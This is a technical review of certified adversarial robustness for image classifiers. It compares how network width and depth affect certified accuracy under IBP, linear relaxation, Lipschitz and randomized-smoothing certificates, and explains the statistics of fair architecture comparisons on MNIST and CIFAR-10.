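The first three doublings of the width raise certified accuracy by 1.05, 0.52 and 0.15 points, and the fourth lowers it by 0.48. Wong and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the network fits its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Clean accuracy drops by only 0.04 points, so the network still labels almost all the lost images correctly but no longer certifies them. If overfitting is the cause, it reduces robustness much more than clean accuracy.

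The training procedure may also have contributed to the fall in certified accuracy from Wide(8) to Wide(16). The time needed to compute the bound exactly grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons, so Wong and colleagues estimated it during training from 50 random projections. On a small network with 16 and 32 filters, training with this estimate gave a certified accuracy of 95.01%, and training with the exact bound gave 95.52%. That difference is about as large as the fall from Wide(8) to Wide(16).

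More than half of the improvement in certified accuracy in each series comes from higher clean accuracy. From Wide(1) to Wide(8), certified accuracy rises by 1.72 points and clean accuracy by 0.95. From Deep(1) to Deep(3), the gains are 1.08 and 0.63 points. The smallest networks therefore have lower certified accuracy partly because their proofs fail and partly because certified training leaves them too little capacity to classify the digits well.

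At this radius, extra neurons seem to have helped more when they added depth than when they added width. Deep(3) has at most 16 filters in any convolutional layer, yet it certifies more images than Wide(8), which has up to 64. The width of the fully connected layer mattered little. The small network and Wide(4) have the same numbers of filters, and their certified accuracies differ by only 0.05 points, even though their fully connected layers have 100 and 512 neurons respectively.

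### A larger network can lose at a larger radius

Wong and colleagues also trained the small network and a larger one at two radii. The larger network has 32 filters in each of its first two convolutional layers and 64 in each of the next two, followed by two fully connected layers of 512 neurons each. It is both wider and deeper than the small one, with almost six times as many hidden neurons, so the comparison can't separate the effects of width and depth.

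| Training and test radius | Small, clean | Small, certified | Large, clean | Large, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.63% | 95.01% | 98.92% | 96.33% |
| 0.3 | 85.13% | 56.90% | 87.39% | 54.34% |

At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the large network's certified accuracy is 1.32 percentage points higher than the small network's. At 0.3, it is 2.56 points lower, although the large network's accuracy on clean images is still 2.26 points higher. At that radius, the large network labels 33.05% of images correctly but without certification, compared with 28.23% for the small network.

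The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10. The large network's certified accuracy was 6.16 points higher than the small one's at a radius of 2/255 and 4.18 points lower at 8/255. A third network had even more hidden neurons but the highest certified accuracy at both radii, 53.89% at 2/255 and 21.78% at 8/255, so the large network's poor result at 8/255 can't be due to its number of neurons alone. The third network was a residual network, which has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next layers and add it back in, usually making deep networks easier to train.

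The large network can do slightly better even when certification is difficult. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.58 on MNIST, it had certificates for 44.53% of the test images, against 43.68% for the smaller network.

### The penalty that leaves filters unused

Wong and colleagues attribute the weak results of large networks to the way the bound restricts the weights. A linear relaxation bounds the margin from below by a·x0 + c − ε‖a‖₁. For a network with one hidden layer, the coefficients in a come from multiplying the two weight matrices together with the slopes of the lines that replace the ReLUs between them. Training on this bound therefore penalises ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the penalty on the same coefficients.

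Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking weights, and Wong and colleagues found that many filters and weights became exactly zero. A layer with 64 filters may then use only some of them, so adding more brings little benefit.

This explains why a larger network might gain nothing at 0.3, but not why it would do worse. It may do worse because the bound is looser on the large network, where more unstable neurons add more error. The verifier certainly failed to certify many robust images. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network with the same method at 0.3, an exact solver certified 73.08% of the test images, 16 points more than the small network's 56.90%. The small and large networks' certified accuracies differ by only 2.56 points, so an exact solver might have reversed their order.

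To use the unused capacity, Wong and colleagues trained several networks in sequence, which they call a cascade. Each new network trains only on the images that the earlier ones failed to certify. At test time, the first network that can certify an image decides its label. At ε = 0.3, a cascade of small networks raised certified accuracy from 56.90% to 66.36%, so more neurons can help at this radius if they belong to separate networks. However, clean accuracy fell from 85.13% to 66.36%. A cascade of large networks reached only 58.38% certified accuracy, so unused capacity is unlikely to be the large networks' only problem.

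### The same designs trained with IBP

With IBP training, the larger design does better even at a radius of 0.4. Gowal and colleagues tested three designs. Their small and medium designs are equivalent to the small and large networks of Wong and colleagues, and the third has many more neurons. They trained each design ten times on MNIST and certified the test images with IBP alone. The number of hidden layers in the table excludes the output layer, and the last column gives the range of the middle half of the ten runs.

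| Network | Hidden layers | Filters per convolutional layer | Median certified accuracy at 0.4 | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 16, 32 | 75.06% | 73.37–76.90% |
| Medium | 6 | 32, 32, 64, 64 | 81.98% | 81.89–82.39% |
| Large | 6 | 64, 64, 128, 128, 128 | 83.67% | 83.26–84.00% |

The medium network gains 6.92 points over the small one by being both deeper and wider. The large network adds another 1.69 points with the same number of hidden layers as the medium one, so this gain comes mainly from width. The small network's results also vary much more from run to run.

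The large design also produced Gowal and colleagues' best certified accuracies at radii of 0.1 and 0.3. Small networks therefore don't generally do better at a large radius. The reversal that Wong and colleagues found at 0.3 must depend on their training method, their verifier or both.

Gowal and colleagues saw the same symptom as Wong and colleagues but drew a different conclusion. The first-layer filters of their small IBP-trained network were mostly close to zero. They took this as a sign that IBP training strongly limits a network's capacity, so they recommend larger networks to compensate. The filters were sparsest in the network trained with Wong and colleagues' method, which fits the idea that this method wastes more of the extra neurons. However, that comparison is only visual and covers one small network design at a radius of 0.1.

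Larger networks also gained less from a tighter bound. Merging the last layer with the subtraction of the scores tightens the IBP bound. With a simpler loss function than the final version, this step raised median certified accuracy at 0.4 by 3.88 points for the small network, but by only 0.28 for the medium and 0.29 for the large. Training had apparently given the larger networks weights for which the bound was already fairly tight without merging.

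Deep and wide networks are harder to train at the start because their intervals can become enormous. Gowal and colleagues give this as the main reason for raising the training radius gradually. Without the gradual increase, no design did better than predicting "1" for every image.

Compute requirements may also have affected the comparison between the two methods. On MNIST, one pass through the training data with Wong and colleagues' method took 74 seconds for the small network and 667 seconds for the large one, even with random projections. Gowal and colleagues couldn't use that method on their largest design. IBP needed little enough compute that they could try many training settings, so their large networks were probably better tuned.

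### Widening a network that is already large

Once a network is about as large as Gowal and colleagues' biggest design, extra width makes little difference on MNIST. Mao and colleagues made CNN7, a standard seven-layer convolutional network, four times as wide. They trained it with IBP and with SABR, which applies IBP to a smaller box inside the perturbation ball, and certified it with a verifier that splits neurons.

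| ε | Training | Clean, standard width | Clean, 4× width | Certified, standard width | Certified, 4× width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | IBP | 98.83% | 98.86% | 98.10% | 98.23% |
| 0.1 | SABR | 98.99% | 98.99% | 98.20% | 98.32% |
| 0.3 | IBP | 97.44% | 97.66% | 93.26% | 93.35% |
| 0.3 | SABR | 98.82% | 98.48% | 93.38% | 93.85% |

Certified accuracy rises in all four rows, but three of the gains are only 9 to 13 images out of 10,000, which could come from the random starting weights. The largest gain, 0.47 points with SABR at radius 0.3, comes with a loss of 0.34 points in clean accuracy, so some of that gain may reflect a different balance between clean and certified accuracy rather than a benefit of width.

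Mao and colleagues point out that the gains are similar in size to those from several years of progress in training methods. This is true, but partly because little room for improvement remains on MNIST. Better training settings can produce gains just as large. Kaulen and colleagues reached 94.00% at 0.3 with retuned IBP training, more than either of the wide networks, although their network may have been a different size.

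On CIFAR-10, doubling the width of CNN7 raised certified accuracy by 0.33 to 1.16 points in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, IBP training at 8/255, it fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. Mao and colleagues write that extra width helped in every setting. Their own results contradict this, but a fall of 0.19 points is too small to show that extra width lowers certified accuracy.

They also varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard, using IBP training on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy kept rising with width, but by smaller and smaller amounts. However, they measured it on the training images, where it could keep rising even if the widest networks overfit and did worse on new images. The result is therefore compatible with the fall that Wong and colleagues found on MNIST test images at 16 times the width.

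### Wide, fully connected networks with small training radii

In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) trained fully connected MNIST networks in which each hidden neuron applies its own learned Bernstein polynomial instead of a ReLU. Their certified training combines the clean loss with an IBP loss, and they chose much smaller training radii for the wider networks. All the networks in the table have four hidden layers.

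| Width | Training radius | Lowest weight on the clean loss | Proved share, certified training | Proved share, bi-Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The radii are training settings, and the networks' certified accuracy at those radii isn't known. Albool and Shoukry took a box of radius 8/255 around each of three test images and asked which points in it have a margin above the box's median. The proved share is the fraction of those points, by volume, for which their program could prove that the margin is above the median, so it isn't certified accuracy.

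For the networks with certified training, this share falls by 0.56 from width 100 to width 500. Much of that fall probably comes from weaker training, because the training radius shrinks tenfold over the same range. The last column, for bi-Lipschitz training, gives a fairer comparison because the training settings barely changed with width. This training limits how much most layers can stretch or shrink distances. In that column, the share falls by only 0.15. Even this may overstate the effect of width, because every network had the same limit of 400 splits, which leaves fewer per neuron in a wide network.

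Albool and Shoukry's use of smaller radii for wider networks is weak evidence that width limits certified training. They don't explain the choice, and Gowal and colleagues trained far larger convolutional networks at a radius of 0.4. Albool and Shoukry may have chosen smaller radii because IBP boxes grow faster in wide layers with random weights, which makes the early stages of training harder. But depth also makes the boxes grow, and they used the same radius of 0.01 for two, three and four hidden layers of 100 neurons.

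### The peak at seven layers

Depth had a clearer limit than width in the experiments of Mao and colleagues. They used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. IBP-certified accuracy on the training images rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell.

This fall occurs on the training images themselves, so overfitting can't explain it. A deeper network should be able to fit those images at least as well as a shallower one, so something in the training must prevent it. Mao and colleagues point to the tightness of the IBP boxes. After training, tightness fell quickly as networks grew to seven layers, but rose again in deeper ones. They interpret the rise as a sign that training restricts the weights of very deep networks more strongly and so lowers their accuracy.

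Their theory for random weights supports this interpretation. Before training, depth lowers tightness much more than width does, so a deeper network needs a much larger correction. But networks without shortcuts can become harder to train as they get deeper, whatever the loss function. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall comes from IBP and how much from this general difficulty.

Below the peak, extra depth seems to bring much larger gains than extra width. Mao and colleagues also report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a four-layer network, which allow a rough comparison with CNN7:

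| Training | Radius | 4 layers | 7 layers | 7 layers, 2× width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 51.3% | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 57.7% | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 31.0% | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 31.2% | 34.12% | 34.95% |

The seven-layer network has a certified accuracy about 3 to 5 points higher than the four-layer one, while doubling its width changes that accuracy by less than one point. The two designs may also differ in width, so depth may not account for the whole gain.

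### Why the results for depth don't conflict

Wong and colleagues found that deeper networks were better, while Mao and colleagues concluded that greater depth doesn't improve the best certified training methods. The two findings mostly concern different ranges of depth. Wong and colleagues' networks Deep(1), Deep(2) and Deep(3) have two, four and six convolutional layers, or at least three, five and seven layers counting the output layer. Mao and colleagues' results also improve with depth over roughly that range.

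The seven layers in CNN7 probably include the output layer too, because Mao and colleagues trace the design to Gowal and colleagues, whose large network has six hidden layers and an output layer. Counted this way, Gowal and colleagues' comparison runs from four layers to seven, so it also stops at the depth where the peak begins.

| Study | Data and radius | Training bound | Layers, with output | Images measured | Effect of more layers |
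|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | MNIST, 0.1 | Linear relaxation | About 3 to 7 | Test | Rises |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST, 0.4 | IBP | 4 to 7 | Test | Rises, with width also increasing |
| Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 3 to 13 | Training | Rises to 7, then falls |

Accuracy may peak at a different depth with other training methods. With linear relaxation training, it might not start to fall until the network has more layers, provided that few neurons are unstable.

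The best depth could also differ on MNIST. IBP's losses in a network with random weights don't depend on the images, which suggests that the same difficulty would arise in very deep MNIST networks. But digits are easier to classify than photographs, so extra layers may stop being useful earlier. A larger training radius could lower the best depth further, because loose boxes do more harm at larger radii. None of these three studies varies depth beyond seven layers on MNIST, so the best depth there remains uncertain.

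## Does the same pattern hold for certificates from Lipschitz bounds and random noise?

The pattern holds only in part. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes, and certificates based on it weaken quickly with depth unless training keeps each layer's own constant small. With such training, extra depth does little harm and can even help. Certificates from random noise use only the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, so width and depth affect them only by changing how accurate those predictions are. Most certificates of both kinds are for the ℓ2 norm, and radii in this section are ℓ2 radii unless otherwise noted.

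### From a margin to a radius

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the image by a distance ε moves its list of ten scores by at most Lε. The margin between two scores can then fall by at most √2 × Lε, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The label therefore cannot change within

certified radius = margin / (√2 × L),

where the margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Brau and colleagues build their tutorial on this formula. Unlike the bounds from IBP and linear relaxation, L is a single number for the whole network. One pass over the test set gives every margin and with it the whole certified-accuracy curve, since certified accuracy at ε is the share of images on which the correct digit leads by more than √2 × Lε.

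No image can time out, so a loose Lipschitz bound only shrinks the certified radii. If the computed L is twice the true constant, every certified radius is half what the true constant would give, and certified accuracy falls to each level at half the radius.

The two-input network from the worked example shows how loose the Lipschitz constant can be. Its margin at (1, 0) is 1, and dividing that by the margin's own Lipschitz constant gives the certified radius, without the factor of √2.

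| Constant used | Value | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4.42 | 0.23 |
| Exact constant over all inputs | 2.55 | 0.39 |
| Exact constant near the image | 2.24 | 0.45 |

The true critical radius is 0.5. A layer's norm is the most its weights can stretch any vector. The norm is √3 for the first layer and √6.5 for the second. Multiplying the two norms assumes that the change the first layer stretches most is also the one the second layer stretches most. In this network, the first layer stretches changes in x2 most, but the second layer partly cancels their effects on the margin (0.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 1).

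Lipschitz constants that hold only near one image are tighter. On MNIST, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports a mean certified radius 6.14 times larger with local constants than with a trivial bound. However, each image requires a separate calculation, and the resulting constant is valid only within the ball used to compute it.

### What depth does to the constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so the usual bound is the product of the layer norms. ReLU contributes a factor of 1 because it never increases distances. With a norm of 2 per layer, the bound is 2⁴ = 16 for four layers and 2⁶ = 64 for six. If the margins stay equal, going from four layers to six cuts every certified radius to a quarter of its value. An image with a margin of 8 has a certified radius of 0.35 with four layers and 0.09 with six.

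Extra layers can also magnify the scores, so margins need not stay equal. Multiplying all the scores by four makes both the margin and the constant four times as large and leaves the radius unchanged. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee a large radius. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

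Width has much less effect on this bound, at least before training. In a square layer with random weights, scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length, the norm is about 2 at any width. Each added layer therefore roughly doubles the factor by which the product overstates the typical stretch, while widening a layer has almost no effect on it. IBP bounds, by contrast, get looser with both width and depth.

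### Keeping the constant small

Globally robust training, or GloRo, includes the certificate in the loss. *Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes how it adds an extra output for "not certified". This output's score is the highest that any other class could reach relative to the predicted class within the radius, according to the Lipschitz bound. Suppose the correct digit scores 5, the next-highest digit scores 3.5 and the margin between them has a Lipschitz constant of 4. At a radius of 0.3, the extra output scores 3.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.7, which is below 5, so the image is certified. With a constant of 6, it would score 5.3 and the image would not be certified. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the outputs then trains the network to increase its margins, reduce its Lipschitz constants or both.

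Another approach uses orthogonal weight matrices to give every layer a norm of exactly 1. These matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so the product of the norms stays at 1 however many layers there are. Multiplying the norms adds no looseness to the bound, because each matrix scales all directions equally.

ReLU can still bring two different inputs closer together, so after many layers the margins may be small even though the bound is still 1. Many of these networks therefore replace ReLU with functions that preserve length, such as sorting the values within small groups of neurons.

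### Depth and width with controlled constants

When the Lipschitz constant is kept under control, adding depth can increase certified accuracy, but whether it does depends on the network's design. Hu, Zou and their colleagues used globally robust training on three types of convolutional network. The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Blocks | Plain | Residual | Linear residual |
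|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62.6% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 55.0% | 59.8% | 64.2% |
| 18 | did not converge | 59.9% | 64.5% |

For a residual block, the usual Lipschitz bound is 1 + K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that the shortcut bypasses. This is exact only if the input and the output of those layers change in the same direction. A linear residual block has only a convolution beside its shortcut, so the block is a single linear operation, and the training program can estimate its norm directly. This design gains 0.8 points from 6 to 18 blocks. The plain network loses 7.6 points from 6 to 12, but training difficulty may explain much of that loss, since the deepest version didn't train at all.

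In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) varied width and depth separately in networks built from orthogonal matrices. They measured certified accuracy at a radius of 1 on 400 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a depth of 32, certified accuracy rose steadily from 22.9% at width 1,024 to 30.0% at width 4,096. At a width of 2,048, it rose from 22.4% at depth 8 to 26.2% at depth 32, then levelled off at 26.9% at depth 64 and 26.8% at depth 128. When every network had about a billion parameters, certified accuracy was between 28.6% and 30.0% for depths from 8 to 128, and was highest at depth 32.

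Greater width can also make two curves cross. These are the same paper's results on CIFAR-10 for two networks of depth 32:

| Width | Clean | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 2,048 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The wider network's certified accuracy is 2.0 points higher at the smallest radius and 2.6 points lower at the largest. The layers have norm 1 at both widths, so a growing product of norms can't explain the loss at the largest radius. The paper attributes such losses in larger networks to overfitting on a small dataset. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the wider network was better at every radius.

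### An MNIST network before and after rounding

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much certified accuracy remains once the proof accounts for rounding. The networks used globally robust training, the radii are in the ℓ2 norm, and the layer counts exclude the output layer.

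| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 8 of 128 | 1 of 256, then 11 of 128 |
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.40% | 89.10% |
| Certified, exact arithmetic | 95.40% | 79.54% |
| Certified, with rounding | 95.17% | 78.47% |
| Certified, with rounding measured | 95.31% | 79.08% |

On MNIST, accounting for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic removes the certificates of 23 correctly classified images out of 10,000. Running the network at higher precision and measuring part of the error, instead of assuming the worst case, restores 14 of them (last row). The check takes about 2 to 5 milliseconds per image on a laptop, but it certifies no images with 16-bit arithmetic.

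Increasing the Lipschitz constant L can't account for rounding errors, because the change in scores from rounding doesn't necessarily shrink as two images get closer. Murray therefore requires the margin to exceed Lε plus a separate bound on the rounding error anywhere in the ball of radius ε.

The danger is slight for normally trained weights. Murray searched for images within the standard radius that would disprove a certificate issued under exact arithmetic, and found none. But someone who controls the weights can cause false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to each neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. Clean accuracy was still 98.33%, and the exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 test images at 0.3. The search found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently for 24 of them. The new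 check certified no images for this network at 0.3.

The certifier can also miscalculate the radius. Power iteration, a common method of estimating a layer's norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an MNIST demonstration in which flawed GloRo code certified 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although most of them had adversarial examples within that radius. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

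The study includes only one MNIST network design, so it can't show how width or depth affects these results. In a test on particle-physics data, Murray trained networks with five hidden layers at widths from 128 to 1,024. With exact arithmetic, the share of certified inputs (including misclassified ones) stayed near 82.5%. The loss from rounding grew from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, but measuring the rounding error reduced that loss to at most 1.4 points.

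### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that takes a vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this vote cannot change within

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

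where p is a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the top label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.06 for p = 60%, 0.32 for 90% and 0.58 for 99%. If p is 50% or less, there is no certificate.

The formula comes from the worst case consistent with p, a classifier with a flat boundary between the top label and all others. Moving the image a distance r straight towards that boundary lowers the top label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals the certified radius.

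Because the true share is unknown, Cohen and colleagues took 100 noisy samples to choose the label and another 100,000 to estimate p, with an error rate of 0.001. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it applies to the vote, not the original network.

The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified, and certified accuracy falls to zero beyond that limit. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, p is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) lists these certified accuracies under standard smoothing for a 50-layer network on 1,000 ImageNet images. The last column adds the maximum radius the formula gives for 100,000 samples.

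| σ | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Predicted end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 55.8% | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 53.4% | 49.2% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 46.4% | 44.0% | 41.4% | 38.0% | 34.0% | 26.4% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 37.2% | 34.4% | 31.8% | 29.8% | 27.4% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 3.81 |

The drop from 41.0% to zero at σ = 0.25 is due to the number of samples, not a sudden weakness in the classifier. More noise extends the curve to larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. On MNIST, *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) plots curves for σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50. With 100,000 samples and the same error rate, such curves must also end by radii of 0.46, 0.95 and 1.91 respectively, whatever the network.

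The proof for randomized smoothing assumes nothing about the original classifier. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, each label's share of the vote has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, regardless of the network's width or depth. A larger network therefore gets larger certificates only if it classifies noisy images more reliably. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues found that smoothing with a 110-layer network gave higher certified accuracy than the networks of Wong and colleagues at every radius, and smoothing with a smaller network did so at all but the smallest radii.

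These certificates can still understate robustness. Cohen and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifications at twice their certified radius and succeeded in 53% of cases. The other 47% may be robust at that radius, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

### Converting between the norms

An ℓ2 radius of 0.3 is a much weaker guarantee on MNIST than an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, because it covers a change to all the pixels of only about 0.011 each. The factor of √784 = 28 between the norms applies in only one direction:

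- A certificate for ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/28.
- A certificate for ℓ∞ radius r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of r.

Murray's certified accuracy of 95.40% at ℓ2 radius 0.3 therefore implies at least 95.40% at ℓ∞ radius 0.0107. Kaulen and colleagues' IBP-trained network has a certified accuracy of 94.00% at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, which implies at least 94.00% at ℓ2 radius 0.3. The two percentages are close, but the second network's guarantee covers far larger changes.

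To guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 (2.8 in ℓ2) with 100,000 samples, smoothing would need σ of at least 0.73, which is very strong noise for pixels between 0 and 1.

Converting the radius also makes verifiers hard to compare. Murray ran DeepPoly, a linear relaxation for ℓ∞ perturbations, on the same networks at the converted radii. In exact arithmetic, it certified 97.09% on MNIST, against 95.40% for the Lipschitz check. DeepPoly's task was easier because the converted ball lies inside the original one, so its higher figure doesn't show that its bounds are tighter. On Fashion MNIST, DeepPoly certified only 49.43%, against 79.54% for the Lipschitz check, even though its task was again easier. Its bounds must be much looser than the Lipschitz bounds on that network, which was trained for the Lipschitz certificate.

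## How can two architectures be compared fairly?

A fair test of width or depth changes only that property. Every network gets equally thorough training, the same verifier and the same test images. Many published comparisons on MNIST fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and the reported differences are often small enough that this could explain them.

### A grid of widths and depths

A simple design is a grid of networks, for example fully connected networks with 50, 100, 200 or 400 neurons per hidden layer and two, four, six or eight hidden layers. Comparing networks that differ only in width or only in depth isolates the effect of that property. The grid also shows whether the effect of width depends on depth.

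Widening or deepening a network adds weights, so a further comparison could hold the number of weights constant. On MNIST, a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons has about 119,000 weights, and so does one with two hidden layers of 129 neurons.

Each size needs its own search for good training settings, with the same number of trials and with held-out training images to judge them. Mao and colleagues report a width experiment where this could matter. They used IBP at ε = 0.1 to train fully connected MNIST networks with six hidden layers:

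| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% |
| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% |

A gain of 12 points is far too large to be chance, whereas widening the much larger CNN7 gained less than half a point. But even the widest network has low clean accuracy for MNIST. If all three networks used the same settings, part of the gain could come from those settings suiting the wide network better.

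The verifier, its settings, the hardware and the time limit should also be the same for every network. Memory limits may still make conditions slightly unequal. When Kaulen and colleagues verified several architectures on CIFAR-10, they could fit 1,024 cases in memory at a time for the smaller networks but only 512 for the widest and deepest. Running the verifier with two time limits, such as 100 and 1,000 seconds, shows whether the ranking of the networks depends on the limit.

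Finally, each design needs several training runs from different random starts. The results should include clean, certified and attack accuracy at every radius, along with the number of undecided images. Kaulen and colleagues needed 51 hours for 300 trials of IBP training on MNIST, so 300 trials for each of 16 designs would take about 820 hours, not counting complete verification.

### Sampling error

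If a verifier certifies a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a certified accuracy of 66%, this gives ±9 points for 100 images, ±3 for 1,000 and ±0.9 for 10,000.

The first 100 MNIST test images are not a random sample. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the digits to their writers. High-school students wrote the digits in the first 5,001 test images. The other 4,999 come from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose much cleaner digits cause few errors. Certified accuracy on the first 100 or 1,000 images is therefore probably lower than on the full test set, so comparing one network's result on the first 1,000 images with another's on all 10,000 would be unfair.

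Using the same images for both networks also makes the comparison more precise. With SABR training at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues' fourfold widening of CNN7 raised certified accuracy from 93.38% to 93.85%, a gain of 47 images out of 10,000. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√((0.9338 × 0.0662 + 0.9385 × 0.0615)/10,000) ≈ 0.35 points.

The gain would then be only 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2.

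The two networks' results are not independent, because most images are easy for both or hard for both. A paired test uses only the images on which the networks differ. If *a* images are certified only for the wide network and *b* only for the standard one, the wide network's gain is *a* − *b* images, with a standard error of about √(*a* + *b*). Yadav and Bottou apply the same test to misclassified digits.

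*CTBENCH* gives an idea of how large a + b might be. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six networks, each with a different certified training method, were certified on each test image. At ε = 0.3, all six were certified on 9,180 images and none on 452. The counts for the remaining images imply that a pair of these networks differs on 163 images on average. If the wide and standard networks also differ on 163, then a is 105 and b is 58, and the gain is 47/√163, or about 3.7 standard errors. The unpaired test is much weaker because it treats the two networks' results as independent, and independent results would differ on about 1,200 images.

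When many designs in a grid are compared, some differences will look significant by chance. Sixteen designs form 120 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about six false positives even if all the designs were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For two networks that differ on 163 images, this raises the required gap from about 25 images to 45. Deciding in advance to compare only neighbours on the grid reduces the number of pairs from 120 to 24.

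Yadav and Bottou's results show how easily one can misidentify the best width. For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, a width of 700 gave the lowest clean error on the usual test set, but a width of 1,100 gave the lowest on 50,000 further digits from the same source. In paired tests on the usual test set, widths from 300 to 1,100 did not differ significantly.

### What repeated training adds

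A paired test on images can show that one trained network is better than another, but not that the wider design would still be better after retraining. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained networks three times with each method. At ε = 0.3, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.21 points across the six methods, with a pooled value of about 0.12 points.

The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.12 × √2, or 0.17 points, even if the designs were equally good. Combining this with the paired image error of 0.13 points gives a standard error of about 0.21. By this estimate, the gain of 0.47 points from widening is about 2.2 standard errors. That is moderate evidence for a benefit, but this was the largest of four width gains on MNIST, so it is the most likely to be partly due to luck.

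The other three gains were 0.09 to 0.13 points. With three runs per width, the standard error from retraining alone would be about 0.10 points, too large to confirm these gains. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about 12 runs per width.

### Comparing whole trade-off fronts

Certified accuracy also depends on how much clean accuracy is lost in training. The wide SABR network lost 0.34 points of clean accuracy as it gained certified accuracy, and different training settings might have produced a similar trade-off in the standard network.

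Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue for comparing trade-off fronts instead of single networks. A result is on a method's front if no other setting improves one measure without making the other worse. To find these fronts, they ran three searches of 100 trials for each method, using a statistical model to choose the next settings based on earlier trials. Fast incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy during the searches, and α,β-CROWN then checked the most promising networks.

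On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP performed almost equally well, and each contributed to the combined front. *CTBENCH* also found smaller gaps when every method had the same training schedule, verifier and tuning effort. The lead of the best certified accuracy over that of IBP fell from 0.52 points in previously published results to 0.15 points.

Claims about size have the same problem, because tuning can matter more than width. Widening the IBP-trained CNN7 fourfold added 0.22 points of clean accuracy and 0.09 points of certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. Kaulen and colleagues' tuned IBP network, at the standard width, scores 1.08 points higher on clean accuracy and 0.74 points higher on certified accuracy than the original standard-width network. It also beats the wide SABR network on both measures. Some of the improvement may come from different software and a different verifier. A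 wide network might also improve with tuning, so a fair test of width needs a separate front for each width.

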